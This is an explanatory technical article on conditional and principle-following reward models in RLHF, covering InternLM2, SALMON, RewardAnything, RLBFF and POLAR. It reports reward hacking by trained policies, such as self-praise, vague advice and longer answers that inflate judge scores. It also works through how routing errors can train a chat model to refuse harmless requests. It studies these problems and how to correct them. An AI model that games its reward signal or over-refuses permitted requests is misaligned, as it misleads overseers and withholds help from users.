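In July 2024, InternLM published three reward models with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters. The model cards state that the developers used them to train InternLM2's chat models. The technical report names InternEvo as the framework for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but XTuner's *Reward Model 介绍*, the toolkit's introduction to reward models, states that the team trained the released models with XTuner. The released models may therefore be retrained versions, or the team may have used one framework for the reward models and another for PPO. The cards also do not say which round of training each model came from.

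According to its introduction, the XTuner toolkit includes both InternLM2 losses, the one that gives less weight to easy pairs and the one that limits the range of scores. The introduction does not mention conditional prompts. Developers can use the losses on their own data. A low-memory option trains the new output layer in full and adjusts the rest of the network through a small set of added weights.

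The cards report results on RewardBench, a public benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI. Each test item has a query, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model succeeds if it gives the better response a higher score. Random guessing would score about 50. The overall score is the average of the scores in four categories.

| Parameters | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
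|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 80.6 | 95.0 | 58.1 | 81.8 | 87.4 |
| 7 billion | 86.6 | 98.6 | 66.7 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| 20 billion | 89.5 | 98.6 | 74.1 | 89.4 | 95.7 |

Model size mattered most in Chat Hard, where the worse response is designed to look attractive. The smallest model did only slightly better than guessing, and the largest scored 16 points higher. In ordinary chat, the difference was less than 4 points.

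These figures do not measure conditioning, because the developers left the conditional prompts out of the test. The 20-billion-parameter model's card says InternLM did this for a fair comparison. This makes sense for a leaderboard, since a prompt about safety would give the model a hint that its competitors lacked. But the models may have lacked an input they had throughout training. Their scores could be higher with suitable prompts, but the cards don't report those scores.

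The Safety category includes dangerous requests that a chat model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound dangerous, like the question about killing a Linux process. The 7-billion-parameter model ranked 88.3% of the pairs in this category correctly using only the query and the responses, which shows how much a model can infer without a system prompt.

In 2025, the laboratory released a different kind of reward model, POLAR, with a model card titled *POLAR 7B Base*. POLAR scores a response by comparing it with a reference response to the same query. The developer sets the standard with this example of a good answer, so the reward model does not need a written condition.

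## How does the condition shape the chat model during reinforcement learning?

A reward model influences the chat model only through the scores it gives during reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues ran PPO for about 400 iterations on about 200,000 queries, or roughly 500 queries per iteration.

### One query through the loop

Suppose the painkiller question is among the 500 queries in an iteration. The policy writes reply B, which gives the maximum dose with a warning. The training program then places a conditional system prompt suited to the query's domain before the question and the reply. The reward model reads all three texts and returns a score, say 1.5.

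The reference model (the frozen copy of the policy's starting point) and the critic receive only the question and the reply. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from reply B's reward of 1.5 and makes the reply more likely if the result exceeds the critic's estimate.

The condition affects the policy only through the reward score. The policy can still learn different standards for different kinds of query, because it can learn to associate requests for poems with the kind of writing the poetry prompt rewards.

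The reward model's system prompt steers the chat model only during training. The developers can change the prompt and train again, but a company using the finished chat model cannot switch it from usefulness to safety this way.

More recent training methods also give the judge more information than the policy. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the policy sees only the scientific question it must answer, while the judge also reads a source passage and a list of weighted criteria. The policy has to learn to answer well without the passage because it will not have the passage when deployed.

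### Settings

Cai and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.01, so a 1-point gain in score offsets the penalty for raising a reply's log-probability by 100 above its starting value. Scores can differ by almost 10 points, so this penalty restrains the policy only loosely, and training depends heavily on the reward model being right.

The learning rate was 0.000001 for the policy and 0.000005 for the critic. To preserve what the policy learned in pretraining, the developers mixed in about half as much pretraining text as PPO data and gave its loss a weight of 0.5. They released the checkpoints that did best on validation sets.

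The critic began as a copy of the reward model without its scoring layer, and trained for 50 iterations before the policy started to change. Compared with a critic that began as the fine-tuned chat model, it had larger errors for about the first 20 iterations of PPO and smaller ones afterwards, and the policy earned higher rewards. Cai and colleagues suggest that the early errors reflect differences between scoring a response and predicting its score. One such difference may be the condition prompt, which the reward model had learned to score with but the critic did not receive.

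### Choosing the prompt

The technical report says little about how queries are matched to prompts, beyond that queries from different domains receive appropriate ones. If a query comes from a collection of coding problems, its source is enough to choose the prompt. But the painkiller question could come from a collection of everyday conversations or one of risky requests, and the two might lead to different prompts.

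If routing always gives a query the same condition, which we can write as z(x), the reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = r\big(x,\ z(x),\ y\big)$$

The reward depends only on the query and the response, as an ordinary reward does. PPO works exactly as it would with an unconditioned reward model that gave the same scores, so any benefit of the condition must come from more accurate scores.

Some developers now write more detailed criteria for each domain. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes a family of models with up to a trillion parameters, uses sets of criteria for writing, translation, emotional dialogue and other tasks to guide its reward model. Others train the reward model to choose how to judge each response. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose between two methods based on the query. For a story, it lists aspects to consider, then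 gives an overall score. For a travel plan, it writes a checklist of requirements, such as the budget and the schedule, and weights them.

The CARE-RL reward model saves this scheme and uses it to score every candidate response to the query, because scores from different schemes would not be comparable. Suppose complying with a request scores +2 for usefulness and −4 for safety, while refusing scores −1 for usefulness and +3 for safety. If the reward model scored the complying reply on usefulness and the refusal on safety, the refusal would lead by 1 point. If it scored the complying reply on safety and the refusal on usefulness, the refusal would lead by 3. Neither margin shows which reply is better on usefulness or which is better on safety.

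Chat models trained with the full CARE-RL method beat the strongest alternative by about 1 point on average across mathematics, chat and instruction-following tests. The method also includes a technique for preserving skills learned in earlier training stages, so the gain can't be attributed to routing alone.

### When one query receives different conditions

Sometimes the condition varies for the same query. A developer may draw conditions at random, as in SALMON, a method that samples principles during training, or a router may send near-identical questions to different prompts. Exact repeats are probably rare among the 200,000 diverse queries in InternLM2's training, but the policy applies what it learns from one phrasing of the painkiller question to other phrasings.

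Let q(z | x) be the share of the time that query x receives condition z. Leaving the KL penalty aside, PPO tries to maximise the average score over queries, conditions and responses:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,z,y)\big]$$

Here 𝔼 stands for an average. The policy writes y without access to z, so its probabilities are the same whichever condition comes up. We can therefore average over the conditions first:

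$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\Big[\sum_z q(z \mid x)\, r(x,z,y)\Big]$$

The KL penalty does not involve z, so adding it back changes nothing in this step. With only a usefulness condition and a safety condition, the expression in brackets is

$$q\, r_{\text{useful}}(x,y) + (1-q)\, r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)$$

This is a weighted sum of two objectives. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the same form for multi-objective RLHF, where the weights add up to 1 and represent a chosen trade-off. Here the weights are routing frequencies, which a developer may never have chosen as a trade-off.

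Averaging also undoes much of what the conditional reward model achieved. In the earlier painkiller example, reply B led by 2.94 under usefulness and trailed by 2.94 under safety. If 60% of such queries are scored for usefulness and the rest for safety, B leads by 0.59 on average. The pooled reward model also favored B, by 0.36, so the policy would learn to prefer B with either reward model.

The critic does not receive the condition as input either, so it can at best predict the average reward across conditions. The same reply will then score above the critic's estimate under one condition and below it under the other. These errors cancel out over many samples, but they make learning slower and noisier.

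### A misrouting example

With the invented scores for complying and refusing, routing errors can change which response earns more on average. If a share q of these requests goes to the usefulness condition, complying earns an average of 2q − 4(1 − q) = 6q − 4, and refusing earns −q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 4q. Complying earns more only if q is above 0.7.

| | Usefulness score | Safety score | Average, 60% to usefulness | Average, 70% to usefulness | Average, 80% to usefulness |
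|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | +2 | −4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Refuse | −1 | +3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

With these scores, an error-prone router produces a chat model that refuses too much. When requests are harmless but sound dangerous, like the question about killing a Linux process, a router that correctly sends 65% of them to usefulness still trains the policy to refuse. When requests really are dangerous, sending just over 30% of them to safety is enough to train the policy to refuse.

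The change at 70% would also be abrupt. At 69%, refusing earns 0.1 points more reward than complying. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the optimal policy therefore multiplies its starting odds of refusing by e^10, or about 22,000. At 71%, it multiplies the odds of complying by the same amount. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the switch would be less extreme, but the policy would not settle at a 70% compliance rate.

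The threshold is 70% rather than 50% because the two replies differ by 7 points in safety but only 3 in usefulness. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) reduces the influence of such differences by standardising each reward across a group of responses before weighting it. With only these two replies, standardising would turn every score into +1 or −1 and move the threshold to 50%. That would be an improvement only if the larger safety gap came from how safety is scored rather than from a greater harm.

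A weighted sum can also prevent a compromise from ever winning. Suppose a third reply gives partial help and scores 0.1 on each objective. It is the only reply with no negative score, but it never wins because either complying or refusing earns at least 0.2 at every value of q. A better compromise, scoring 1 on each objective, would win whenever q was between 0.5 and about 0.83. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a basic limitation of fixed weights: some of the best available trade-offs can't be reached however the developer sets them.

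A developer can avoid the problem by putting both standards into a single condition. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two ways of using a list of criteria written for each query. In the first, a judge model checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weighted results. In the second, the judge reads the whole list with its weights and gives one overall score. Because the second method doesn't require a weighted sum, the judge could give a dangerous reply a low score however useful it was, but the developer has to trust the judge to balance the criteria sensibly.

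### Repairing the reward model between rounds

The "online" part of COOL RLHF deals with reward hacking, which becomes more common as the policy's scores rise. Cai and colleagues updated the reward model with new preference data over three rounds of training. They describe two sources of this data, a fast path and a slow path.

The fast path is for hacks that the developers have already spotted. Suppose the policy starts ending every reply with a paragraph of reassurance because this raises its score. (This example is invented, since Cai and colleagues do not describe any of the hacks they found.) After the round, the developers compare responses from early and late in training, build preference pairs that show the pattern, and add them to the reward model's training data. Cai and colleagues say that 20 to 100 pairs are enough to suppress a pattern significantly.

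That is far fewer than the original 2.4 million pairs, but it could plausibly work because the reward model ranks these pairs wrongly at first, so the focal loss counts them in full while it discounts most of the easy pairs. The new pairs also all push the reward model in the same direction. But Cai and colleagues don't report measurements from before and after a patch, or say whether a patch made under one conditional prompt also works under the others. A reward model that scores the closing paragraph highly under its dialogue prompt may also do so under its article-writing prompt.

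The slow path is meant to improve the reward model overall, especially at judging the high-scoring responses that a trained policy produces. Professional annotators compare responses from the fine-tuned model and from early and late stages of PPO. Because this takes time, each round uses only the labels ready when it starts, and these may not cover the newest policy's responses. The fast path can partly fill this gap, but only for problems someone has noticed. Over the three rounds, the team collected thousands of patches and online preference pairs.

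Such repairs are still needed even with detailed conditions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines policies trained with rewards based on written criteria. On research questions, a judge model chose the trained policies' answers over the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs. At most 1% of the chosen answers passed a redundancy check, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model.

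### InternLM2-Chat before and after

InternLM released the chat models from before and after COOL RLHF so that others could study its effects. Cai and colleagues tested both versions on five benchmarks of chat quality. AlpacaEval and CompassArena report the percentage of comparisons a model wins, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. In MT-Bench and AlignBench, a judge model scores each answer out of 10. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses obey exact instructions, such as writing in capitals or including a keyword.

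| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 20B before | 20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (English, % won) | 6.9 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench (English, out of 10) | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| CompassArena (Chinese, % won) | 14.1 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| AlignBench (Chinese, out of 10) | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| IFEval (% correct) | 48.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

After reinforcement learning, the models improved on all four benchmarks that use a model as judge and got worse on IFEval, which a program checks. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the standard error of each score is roughly 2 points. The smaller model's decline could be chance, but the larger model's decline of 6.5 points is harder to attribute to chance. When Cai and colleagues discuss IFEval, they cite the scores from before reinforcement learning and do not mention the declines. According to InternLM's January 2024 documentation,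 the final chat models follow instructions better, which may be true of everyday requests but not of IFEval prompts.

Exam scores barely changed. Across five sets of mostly multiple-choice questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 58.8 to 58.5 and the 20-billion-parameter model's from 61.1 to 60.6. Math scores changed more. The smaller model gained 1.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, but lost 5.1 on the Chinese part of MathBench.

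Some of the improvement in chat may come from longer answers. In InternLM's published AlpacaEval results, the 20-billion-parameter model's answers were the longest of the 11 models listed, 74% longer than GPT-4's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one version of GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. A statistical correction for length narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The models that fell furthest in the ranking after the correction were open models trained with RLHF. InternLM did not list the length of the earlier version's answers, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 8.0% to 21.8% came from longer answers.

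Even a gain in real quality would not show that the condition helped, because the earlier models had not gone through PPO, while the final ones had, with millions of preference pairs, three rounds of repairs and extra pretraining text. To isolate the condition's effect, someone would need to repeat the whole procedure with a reward model trained on the same pairs without system prompts, then compare the two chat models. Cai and colleagues compared only the reward models this way, and a reward model that ranks 4% more pairs correctly does not necessarily produce a better policy. None of the five chat benchmarks focuses on harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about the conflict between helpfulness and safety.

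### If the policy also reads the condition

A developer can instead show the condition to the policy as well. The policy then writes its response from both texts, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x,z)}\big[r(x,z,y)\big]$$

When the policy sees the condition z, its response can depend on z, so we can't average the rewards over conditions first. In the misrouting example, the policy could comply under the usefulness condition for 2 points and refuse under the safety condition for 3. With 70% of requests sent to the usefulness condition, it would average 2.3 points, compared with 0.2 for a policy that cannot see the condition. The condition would also still affect responses after training, so users could switch between objectives.

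Several recent methods condition the policy on numerical weights instead of a written standard. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the query and combines separate rewards in the same proportions. *One Model for All* (2026) also adds the numbers to the prompt, but trains the policy to produce responses whose rewards match them. Neither method needs a conditional reward model, because the policy adapts to the prompt and each objective can keep its own reward.

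*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that control through a prompt can be weak and can depend on exactly how the developer writes the objective weights. Some methods therefore build these weights into the network, for example by using them to mix small sets of added parameters, one set for each objective.

A visible condition also lets whoever writes it steer the policy. If a user can set the condition to usefulness alone, the policy may answer a dangerous request with the reply that scores +2 for usefulness and −4 for safety. A developer who doesn't want users to make that choice has a reason to hide the condition from the policy, as InternLM2's developers did.

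## How can a reward model be trained to follow conditions it has not seen?

In InternLM2's design, each new standard needs its own preference pairs and another round of training. A reward model that could follow any written principle would need only a sentence stating the new standard. A pharmacy could write "Give the dose if the packet states it" and start scoring replies by that rule the same day.

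Training on a few fixed prompts is unlikely to teach a reward model to follow new conditions, because the model can treat each prompt as just the name of a dataset. The training data needs many different principles, and changing the principle must sometimes change which of two responses is better. Human labels for such data are expensive, so most researchers have used language models to label it instead.

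### Labels that change with the principle

An early design came from Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*. They wrote ten principles for the training data, covering qualities such as conciseness, honesty, ethics and creativity. Their fine-tuned chat model wrote two responses to each of about 9,800 questions, then judged each pair under one principle at a time by choosing between the letters A and B. The gap between the log-probabilities of the two letters measures how strongly principle z_i favours one response:

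$$d_i = \log P(\text{first response} \mid x, z_i) - \log P(\text{second response} \mid x, z_i)$$

Language models can favour an option because of its position, so Sun and colleagues swapped the responses, asked again and averaged the results.

They also wrote a negative version of each principle. The negative version of conciseness, for instance, asks the response to avoid answering the question directly. To make a training example, a program draws several principles at random and negates some of them, which reverses the sign of their gaps. The principle with the largest gap in either direction then sets the label. In an example from the paper's appendix, the gaps come from scores for each response:

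| Principle | First response | Second response | Gap | Gap with Ethical negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

The second response wins under the ordinary Ethical principle because its 2-point lead is the largest gap, but the first response wins when that principle is negated. The query and responses are the same, so a reward model that ignored the principles could not predict the label.

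If Sun and colleagues had added up the gaps, the ordinary version of this example would have been a tie. Their rule gives a clear label, but it uses only the principle with the largest gap, even though the reward model's input includes an instruction to meet all of them. The rule can also produce labels that no single score per response can reproduce. Suppose response P scores 1, 3 and 5 on three principles, Q scores 4, 1 and 3, and R scores 2, 4 and 1. Q then beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R. SALMON's data has only two responses per query, so it contains no such cycles, but its reward model can still only approximate the rule.

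SALMON places the principles after the query and the response, whereas InternLM2 places its prompt first. SALMON's network therefore represents the response the same way under every principle, and the principles affect only the steps between the response and the score. A developer could process a response once and then score it under many principles with little extra computation. The drawback is that a principle cannot change which details the network picks out as it processes the response. Sun and colleagues do not compare the two orders.

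### Drawing principles during reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues used 14 principles for PPO. About half, such as using vivid language and protecting privacy, have no close counterpart among the ten in the reward model's training data. The reward model therefore had to score responses by some principles it had not trained on, though the paper does not measure how accurately it applied each one.

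Each query receives three principles drawn at random from a set of 14. If all were equally likely, the Ethical principle would appear for about 21% of queries, and the reward model would score most replies to dangerous requests without it. Sun and colleagues therefore drew it more often for red-teaming queries, which people write to provoke harmful answers. They also drew the principle about consistent reasoning more often for reasoning problems. They don't report how much more often they drew either one.

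This is a simple form of routing. Because the policy does not receive the principles, drawing the Ethical principle more often gives ethics more weight in the policy's training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that drawing principles at random is a limitation, because some tasks need their own principles.

The written principles did not control everything. Sun and colleagues found that their labelling model sometimes failed to recognise the more helpful response, so they added two rewards that a program calculates. One favours replies in the user's language. The other is proportional to length, with a coefficient of 5 for general questions and −2 for reasoning questions:

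$$\text{length reward} = c \times \frac{\text{tokens in the response}}{1024}$$

A general answer gains about 1 point for every 200 extra tokens. The list of principles for PPO also leaves out conciseness, which was on the training list.

The resulting 70-billion-parameter chat model, Dromedary-2, rose from 6.91 to 7.37 on MT-Bench during PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. Some of that gain may come from longer answers, which the bonus rewarded. The 2023 result is now mainly interesting for how little human work it took. The team wrote 31 principles and six example conversations and collected no new human preference labels, although they first trained the reward model on about 320,000 preference pairs from public datasets.

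### A written prohibition instead of new labels

In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found three kinds of reward hacking. The policy offered vague, high-level advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own response, and taught more than the user had asked for, for instance by adding a similar worked example after solving a math problem.

Sun and colleagues wrote a prohibition for each reward-hacking pattern and added it to the principles during PPO, keeping the same reward model. The one against self-praise tells the AI to avoid commenting on its own response. InternLM2's developers instead patched such patterns with new preference pairs. Sun and colleagues credit the negated principles in the training data for the reward model's ability to follow prohibitions.

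To test this, they took pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data and added a passage to one response in each pair, claiming that the response "perfectly engages with the instruction" and is helpful, accurate and safe. The paper does not state which response received the passage, but the results make sense only if it was the worse one. The table shows how often each version of the reward model ranked the pairs correctly.

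| Principles given to the reward model | Original pairs (%) | Pairs with self-praise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary reward model) | 71.8 | 56.3 |
| Helpfulness | 72.1 | 17.3 |
| Safety | 59.2 | 15.0 |
| Prohibition on self-praise | 69.8 | 89.8 |

The prohibition raised accuracy from 17.3% to 89.8% and lowered accuracy on the original pairs by about 2 points. But 89.8% is 20 points above the model's accuracy on the original pairs, and self-praise can't have made the better answers easier to recognise, so the model must have been penalising the passage itself. A program that searched for the passage would have scored 100%. The test therefore measures whether the reward model follows the prohibition, and provides little evidence about how well it judges the rest of the response.

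Without the prohibition, the conditioned versions did much worse than the ordinary reward model. One likely reason is that the ordinary model had not trained on SALMON's synthetic labels. The chat model that produced those labels ranked only 20.0% of the altered pairs correctly when asked which response was more helpful, and the conditioned versions may have learned the same weakness from it. A written principle can correct the weakness, but only after someone has noticed it. Sun and colleagues describe all three prohibitions as markedly effective but give figures only for the one against self-praise.

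### Reasoning about the principle first

SALMON's reward model produces its score in a single step. *RewardAnything*, by researchers at Peking University, WeChat AI and other institutions, instead trains a model to write out its reasoning before scoring. Given a principle, a query and a list of responses, the model assesses how well the responses follow the principle, then scores each one and ranks them.

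The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set aside 50 of them for testing. For each pairing of a principle with a query, several language models wrote responses that tried to follow the principle. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acted as judges and scored and ranked the responses. An algorithm then kept the longest ranking in which enough of the four judges, such as three, supported every pairwise comparison. This produced about 4,000 training lists, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs.

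The reward model is Qwen3-8B, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, further trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several outputs for one input and reinforces those that do better than the rest of the group. Each output is a complete evaluation of a list of responses, and its reward depends mainly on how well it matches the judges' consensus. Larger mistakes lower the reward more, so if three responses deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers it more than swapping the last two.

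The training algorithm seems to matter. When the researchers replaced GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, accuracy on the held-out principles fell from 81.9% to 62.3%, below the 71.3% that Qwen3-8B scored without this training. They suggest that the fine-tuned model memorised its examples. They also liken this version to SALMON, but the comparison is loose because SALMON's reward model learned to output a single number from preference pairs. Switching off the GRPO-trained model's written reasoning at test time reduced its accuracy to 73.9%.

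The wording of a principle also affects accuracy. One test compared several principles on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that pits short, correct responses against long, incorrect ones. A principle that asked only for correctness gave 82.5% accuracy, and one that used length only to break ties gave 81.6%. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance. Asking for responses that were "accurate and detailed" could even work less well than the vague "Good responses are preferred." Developers therefore still have to decide what should happen when parts of a condition conflict.

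### Yes-or-no judgements

RewardAnything takes its principles and training labels from a research team and a few language models. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) takes them from people's written comments. The team started with 40,821 sets of responses on which more than 7,000 annotators had commented. A language model turned each comment into principles, each with a verdict. For example, if an annotator wrote that some code lacked comments where it mattered, the record would be "includes inline comments: no".

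Wang and colleagues required the language model to cite a passage from the annotator's comment, and a program rejected citations that did not match the original text. They also removed verdicts of "partially" and kept a principle only if all the annotators of a response had raised something similar. These filters cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000. In a small check, at least two of the three volunteers agreed with the extracted principle and verdict in 88.9% of cases.

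The reward model then learned to answer whether a response satisfies a given principle. Its score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$r(x,z,y) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x,z,y) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x,z,y)$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 1.39. A score of 0 means that the model considers both answers equally likely, so a single score is meaningful on its own, unlike under the Bradley-Terry model. However, the score measures confidence that the response meets the principle, which may differ from how well it does so. Two clear replies can both get a confident "yes" on clarity even if people would prefer one of them.

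Wang and colleagues trained two versions. The fast one, built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, produces a single token and takes less than 0.1 seconds per task. The slower one, built on Qwen3-32B, reasons first and takes more than 10 seconds. InternLM2 had 200,000 queries. Scoring that many responses one after another would take about 6 hours with the fast version and more than 23 days with the slower one. RewardAnything also writes long reasoning, but does so once for a whole list of responses.

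The fast version outscored an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on similar data on two benchmarks that mostly test correctness, with 83.6% against 78.5% on RM-Bench and 76.3% against 68.9% on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues chose a principle to suit each part of each benchmark. When they used accuracy of information as the principle throughout, the scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%. So 5.4 points of the 7.4-point lead on JudgeBench depended on choosing a suitable principle for each part, which is another case of the routing problem.

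RewardAnything reports a score of 86.4% on RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues put the score at 83.1% because they consider the original formula a mistake and average the four domains equally. By that calculation, RewardAnything and the fast NVIDIA model score about the same.

### Tests on unseen principles

Sun and colleagues released Dromedary-2, but *RewardAnything* reports that they did not release SALMON's reward model or its synthetic data, so others could not easily study how the reward model handled new principles. The two 2025 projects each built a benchmark for principle-following.

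RewardAnything's benchmark, RABench, uses the 50 principles held out from training. It includes only rankings that both human annotators considered valid. RewardAnything ranked 81.9% of the pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%. GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it was one of the four judges that produced the benchmark's rankings.

Each item in NVIDIA's PrincipleBench is a pair of responses, and all three human annotators agreed that one meets a principle and the other does not. The principles cover seven qualities, including clarity, accuracy, relevance and lack of repetition. NVIDIA's fast model scored 91.6% and its reasoning version scored 83.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about mathematics and code focus too much on correctness when they judge other qualities.

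Both benchmarks also have results for a reward model that works without principles, which give a better baseline than random guessing.

| | RABench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|
| Principles in the test | 50 held out from a pool of 200 | 7 qualities, several of them common in training |
| Size | 31,806 pairs | 487 pairs |
| Accuracy with principles | 81.9% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy without principles | 67.4% | 89.5% |
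| Difference | 14.5 points | 2.1 points |

On RABench, a version of RewardAnything that was given no principles in training or testing still ranked about two-thirds of the pairs correctly. A capable chat model tends both to follow its instructions and to write well, so the response with higher general quality is often the correct one. The full model's 14.5-point lead over this version is good evidence that it uses principles it has not seen. But the same team wrote the training and test principles, which fall into the same five categories, so the result may not extend to other kinds of conditions, such as a hospital's rules on what staff may tell relatives.

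PrincipleBench provides much weaker evidence. Clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common subjects of the training principles, so the model had seen much of what the benchmark tests. Most people want these qualities in any response, and the Bradley-Terry model came within 2.1 points, or about 10 pairs, without reading a principle. More than half of the 1,414 distinct training principles are single words, so we don't know how well the model would handle a long rule with exceptions.

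RewardAnything scored 73.5% on PrincipleBench, below even the reward models that are given no principle. Part of the gap may come from how Wang and colleagues scored it. Models that compare responses, such as RewardAnything, had to choose correctly in both orders, while order does not affect models that score each response separately. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything chose correctly 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. It is also much smaller than NVIDIA's model. Wang and colleagues could not test their own models on RABench, RewardAnything's benchmark, because it was not yet public.

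In the data described earlier, Pitis and colleagues showed a model the same pair of responses under opposite principles. Neither benchmark depends on doing this, so a high score can come partly from recognising good writing.

### Training chat models with these rewards

Wang and colleagues used the reasoning version of their reward model to train Qwen3-32B. For each query, the reward model applied a principle that annotators had raised about a response to that query. Qwen3-32B did not see the principle. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult chat requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry model. The gap is well outside the reported margins of about 1.6 points. However, only the conditioned reward model reasoned before scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the principles.

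*RewardAnything* tests a principle outside its pool of 200, under which the policy should refuse harmful requests gently and offer alternatives, without refusing safe ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 queries, with this principle as the only description of the behavior they wanted. The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than either the original model or one trained with a conventional reward model, and more of its refusals of unsafe requests offered alternatives. This test is closer to what a developer would do in practice than a ranking benchmark is, but it covers only one principle.

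### A reference answer instead of a principle

POLAR, which Shanghai AI Laboratory developed with Fudan University, takes a reference answer instead of a written condition. This is appealing because some standards are easier to show than to describe.

The argument for this starts from the KL penalty. Under that penalty, the optimal policy π* raises the probability of a response in line with its reward. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, turn the relationship round:

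$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each query}$$

A reward therefore measures how much more likely the response is under the target policy than under the starting policy. On this view, a reward model needs to recognise whether a response could have come from the target policy, and it can learn to do this without any human standard. Dou and colleagues add that listing every standard is hopeless, since most have an opposite that reverses the ranking.

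During pre-training, POLAR receives a query and a reference response from one language model. It learns to score another response from the same model above a response from a different model. If a₁ and a₂ come from the same model and b comes from another, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

where the middle input is the reference. A shorter stage then brings in human preferences. People rank three responses to the same query, the best becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the runner-up above the worst.

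In a test of human preferences on creative writing, the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR chose correctly 85.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier reward model. The test suited POLAR because the models had to choose between the second- and third-ranked responses, with the top-ranked response as the reference. Dou and colleagues also tested the other reward models with the reference and kept the better of each model's two results, but those models had not been trained with references.

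The reinforcement learning results are more useful. With POLAR as the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.4 to 56.3 on average across 20 benchmarks. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model brought it to only 48.1. Experiments on another policy, InternLM3-8B, help separate the causes:

| Reward model (7 billion parameters) | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 56.5 |
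| Ordinary, without references or pre-training | 59.7 |
| With references, without pre-training | 60.8 |
| POLAR, with both | 63.2 |

References added about 1 point and pre-training another 2.4. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate the reference answers left its average at 56.4, so the gain did not come from the answers alone. The reward model without pre-training was competitive at predicting human preferences but produced a worse policy. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks such as RABench, which measure only how well a reward model ranks responses.

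A reference can convey tone, structure and level of detail at once, including qualities the developer would struggle to describe. It also sets the standard for each query. For the painkiller question, reply B should score well if the reference gives the dose with a warning, and reply A should score well if the reference tells the user to ask a pharmacist.

But POLAR needs a reference for every training query, while a one-sentence instruction can serve 200,000 queries. To make all replies shorter, a developer would have to rewrite the references instead of adding "be concise". A reference also doesn't show which of its features matter, so POLAR may give a low score to a sound answer that takes a different approach. The developer cannot read the standard it applied.

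### Conditions that the judge can revise

Most of these designs leave the condition as the developer wrote it, but *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a reward model that can revise it. The model judges AI agents that carry out data science projects. Like RewardAnything, it receives its criteria as text, but it judges a long series of actions and the files they produce. Revising the criteria could help when an agent meets a problem nobody foresaw. It also means the developer's text no longer fully determines the standard, so someone would need to check the revisions.

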